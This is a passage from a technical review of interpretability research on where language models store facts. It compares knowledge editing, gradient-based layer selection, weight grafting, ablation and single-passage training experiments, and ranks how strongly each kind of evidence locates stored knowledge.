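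Conversely, a successful edit is also weak evidence of where a fact is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness, which is a broader behaviour than recalling one fact. In a model with 7 billion weights, they used probes to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separated true from false answers. Steering these heads with a simple method worked far better than steering random ones. But when they optimised the intervention for each set of heads, random sets often worked just as well, so the selected heads' apparent advantage came from the weak steering method. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had scored well on the probes.

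Editing a fact changes the model in a known place. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) tested whether edited facts in GPT-2 XL survived further training of a few neighbouring layers at a time. The model lost most edited facts when the trained layers were centred on layer 10, where the edit was made. When training changed only layers after 40, the model retained edited facts as well as it retained facts it already knew. These results confirm where the edit stored the new information, but the original fact may have been in other layers.

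### A gradient score for choosing the layer

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, use weight gradients to choose where to edit. Their method, Layer Gradient Analysis, computes two gradients for each MLP layer L: g for the old answer and g′ for the new one. The layer's score is their dot product, summed over a small sample of facts:

score(L) = Σ g_L · g′_L

This is the layer term of TracIn at one checkpoint, with the old answer as the query and the new answer as the training example.

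The derivation starts from the smallest change Δ to a layer's weights that would lower the new answer's loss by a chosen amount δ. To first order, this requires

g′ · Δ = −δ

The shortest such Δ points directly against g′ and has length δ/‖g′‖. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so for one fact with a positive score φ = g · g′,

‖g′‖ ≥ φ/‖g‖ ≥ φ/M

where M is the largest value of ‖g‖ in any layer. The required change is therefore at most δM/φ. A higher score guarantees a lower limit on the size of the edit, which Datta and colleagues expect to do less damage to other knowledge.

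The algebra is correct but gives little reason to include the old answer. The required length, δ/‖g′‖, depends only on the new answer's gradient, and replacing that length with an upper bound can change the ranking of layers. Suppose that g and g′ are both (1, 0) in one layer, and that in another layer g is (0, 1) and g′ is (3, 0). The first layer scores 1 and the second scores 0, but the second needs a change only a third as large.

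A positive score also means that a small gradient step towards the new answer would make the old answer more likely too, which is a strange property to look for when replacing one with the other. The score may identify layers that do preparation common to both answers, such as making place names in general more likely. If the model already gives the old answer with near certainty, g is almost zero everywhere, so that fact hardly affects any layer's total.

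To test whether including the old answer helps, Datta and colleagues ranked layers by the norm of g′ alone. On WikiBio, a set of biographical facts, this lowered the overall editing score for GPT-2 XL from 0.733 to 0.494. For LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, it gave the same results as the full ranking score. Including the old answer therefore helped only one of the three models in this test.

The method discards layers whose scores are outliers before choosing the highest-scoring layer, because Datta and colleagues regard extreme gradients as unreliable. It could therefore rule out a layer with an exceptionally large gradient, even though the storage inference would point to that layer.

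The main comparison with random layers used a refined version of ROME on ZSRE, a set of factual questions. The table gives the percentage of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicted correctly.

| Model | Original question: random layer | Causal tracing | Gradient score | Rephrased question: random layer | Causal tracing | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85.4% | 96.7% | 98.5% | 59.2% | 74.7% | 81.5% |
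| LLaMA2-7B | 95.8% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 81.2% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 82.0% | 85.8% | 95.4% | 76.9% | 70.4% | 88.0% |

On the original questions, choosing a layer by gradient score beat choosing one at random by 13 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and by half a point in LLaMA2. Almost any layer apparently worked in LLaMA2, although the choice mattered more for rephrased questions. The random figures are averages over only three layers per model, so one poor layer could account for much of the gap in GPT-2 XL. For example, two layers at 98% and one at 60% would average 85.3%.

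For GPT-2 XL on a set of recent facts, an earlier method based only on the new answer's gradient did slightly better than the score with all three editing methods. The score's speed advantage is clearer, since computing the scores was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying an edit at every layer.

### The same layers for most facts

Datta and colleagues also edited every layer in turn to find the best one for each dataset. They call a layer "golden" if using it for all facts works nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. On ZSRE, the gap between the two approaches was 0.1 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, 0.2 in LLaMA2 and 2.3 in Gemma3. On WikiBio, it was 6.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 in Gemma3. The table shows the best single layer for each dataset.

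| Model | ZSRE | WikiBio | WikiCounterfact | WikiRecent | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 10 | 13 | 12 | 19 | 4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 18 | 13 | 13 | 19 | 35 |

They conclude that the best layer depends on the model and hardly at all on the data. GPT-2 XL fits this description well. In the other two models, the best layer varies a good deal between datasets, but the choice often makes little difference. In Gemma3, layer 35 was best for CounterFact with a perfect score, while layer 8, chosen from a small sample, reached 99.4%. Across all the models and datasets, using a layer chosen on a different dataset changed the result by only about 1.8 points on average. An equally good summary is that many layers work and some models have a few bad ones.

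Either way, we learn little about a particular fact from the layer where editing it works best. If edits about rivers, actors and capitals all work at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, a successful edit there to "The capital of Velmora is" can't show that this fact has a special connection to the layer. This resembles the earlier result that a model's gradient profile has nearly the same shape for very different examples. The gradient score averages over facts, which is sensible for finding a generally useful layer but removes whatever was specific to one fact.

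Example-specific profiles could still contain useful information about editing. A researcher could test this by comparing each fact's scores with those of matched controls and checking whether the differences predict the best layer to edit for that fact. WikiBio would be a good place to start because choosing a layer for each fact could improve editing most there.

### Moving fine-tuned weights into the original model

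An edit puts new information where the experimenter chooses, so finding where ordinary training puts it requires a different test. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on new facts, then copy some of the changed weights into the original model. If the original model then gives the new answers, those weights are sufficient to produce them. The copied weights can also vary by token, so the model can use fine-tuned weights while processing an actor's name and original weights for the rest of the sentence. Unlike copying activations, copying weights leaves earlier results in the residual stream intact.

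Nief and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. Each fine-tuning set had about 10,000 short texts covering 1,000 invented film facts, such as which two actors star together. The test prompt named the first actor, and the model had to supply the second. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

Using fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and on the last token of the prompt nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero. Nief and colleagues describe two pathways:

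- In enrichment, the model adds information about the film partner while it processes the first actor's name.
- In recall, it retrieves the partner at the last token, just before answering.

The model sometimes needed both pathways and sometimes only one. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the two older models. GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment, which fits Meng and colleagues' finding that the subject's last token matters in that model.

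A layer uses the same weights at every token, so the two pathways may share some of the fine-tuned weights. To locate recall by layer, Nief and colleagues trained one model on the facts in both directions and another on the same kind of sentence, but only in the opposite direction from the test. This taught the second model the format without enabling it to answer. They then moved weights from the first model into the second at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, most of the ability to answer came from the last quarter of the layers, through the MLP blocks and the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads. The other attention weights made little difference once the model had learned the format.

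The result also held, more weakly, for Gemma fine-tuned on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rewritten versions of each. But training on many facts at once may mostly change different layers from training on one, and the experiment didn't locate enrichment by layer. If enrichment depends on lower layers than recall does, a new fact could have two real peaks in its depth profile, and choosing only the larger peak would miss either enrichment or recall.

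Grafting also guards against reading too much into the size of a weight change. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the weights of OLMo2-13B changed least in the early layers and increasingly after the midpoint. It infers that late layers hold most of the knowledge required for the new task. This is the same inference about where knowledge is stored, based on weight changes instead of gradients. The paper's other experiment is a better test because it swaps groups of layers between the original and fine-tuned models and so measures the effect of the changes.

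*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained a small network with one hidden layer on 8,192 key-value pairs, then fine-tuned it on new pairs. The paper concludes that fine-tuning on new facts mostly alters the memories in MLP blocks. The experiment makes this plausible, but the network has no attention layers, so it can't show how a transformer would divide the change between attention and MLP blocks.

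### Training on one new fact or passage

The most direct experiment would be to train two identical copies of a model, only one of them on a single new fact, and compare them layer by layer. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, came close. They trained 32 models from scratch, each with 124 million weights, with eight models in each of four conditions. In three of the conditions, at step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 texts in a batch with a text containing a 194-token passage. The passage was about a real person, about an invented one, or made of random characters. Models with the same random seed were identical up to that step and saw the same data afterwards.

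Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two readable passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other. Their average loss per token was about 0.04 lower, equivalent to making each token 4% more likely, and the difference appeared for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it. Yet the final weights of models with and without an inserted passage differed by 44.1% of the distance between models trained with different seeds. The conditions did not differ detectably at any layer on a measure of representational similarity.

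A single example can lead to a large and lasting difference in weights even when the model has apparently forgotten it. Speck and Shepard compared the layers only at the end, after the difference had spread through thousands of later steps, so its size at each layer would not show where the passage had been stored. Measuring the layers at step 250, when the model still had some memory of the passage, would have shown more about storage.

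Other studies show how hard it is to tell whether a model has stored a fact at all. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), one gradient step left recall at 3%. Twenty passes raised it to 100% for the exact wording but only 50% for a rephrased question. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues wrote 20 invented facts into a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, one after another. When they wrote each fact by repeating the same statement, the final model answered only 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly. But in the 54 cases where it failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of its original gain in log-probability, so judging by answers alone would have counted these facts as lost.

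Neither study measured individual layers. Both imply that a layer-by-layer experiment should test several phrasings and record probabilities as well as answers, because a layer might matter for one wording but not another.

### Ranking the evidence

The two-layer network from the start of this section shows how the main tests can disagree. Its weights both started at 0 and are now 1.9 and 0, and its score for "Tarsk" is 1.9.

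| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Score after setting the layer's weight to zero | 0 | 1.9 |
| Score after moving only this layer's weight into the original network | 1.9 | 0 |
| Change in weight needed to raise the score to 3 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

Ablation (setting weights to zero) and grafting correctly identify layer 1 as the layer that stores the fact. The gradient and the edit favour layer 2, because its larger input gives a change in its weight more effect.

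Grafting gives the strongest evidence about where training stored a fact. Copying a layer's changes into the original model tests whether they are sufficient for the model to recall the fact, and restoring that layer's original weights in the trained model tests whether they are necessary. Both tests are needed because two layers' changes may work only together, or each may be enough alone. The method requires copies of the model from before and after it learned the fact, which are easy to get for fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, these would have to be checkpoints saved during the run, and much else would have changed between them.

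The second method, ablation, can show that the model needs certain weights to give an answer, but zeroing them also removes everything else they do. For instance, deleting the Pythia embeddings with the highest influence scores damaged performance on ordinary text as much as on memorised text. A drop in recall of one fact is convincing only if the model still recalls similar facts, and even then the model might use the weights to look the fact up rather than to store it.

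A successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer. It is weaker evidence of storage than ablation is, because an edit can succeed in a layer that contributed nothing to the original answer, as in the last row of the table. For someone who only wants to correct the model, though, editing is the most relevant of the four tests.

Gradient size is the weakest evidence of storage because it measures only how sensitive the loss is to a small change in a layer's weights at one moment. But it is the only one of the four measurements that a researcher can make before training, without changing any weights. A useful experiment would record the gradient profile for the Velmora sentence before and during training, then graft each layer's changes separately. Repeating this for a few hundred invented facts would show whether a layer with an unusually large gradient for one fact also ends up storing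 an unusually large share of it.
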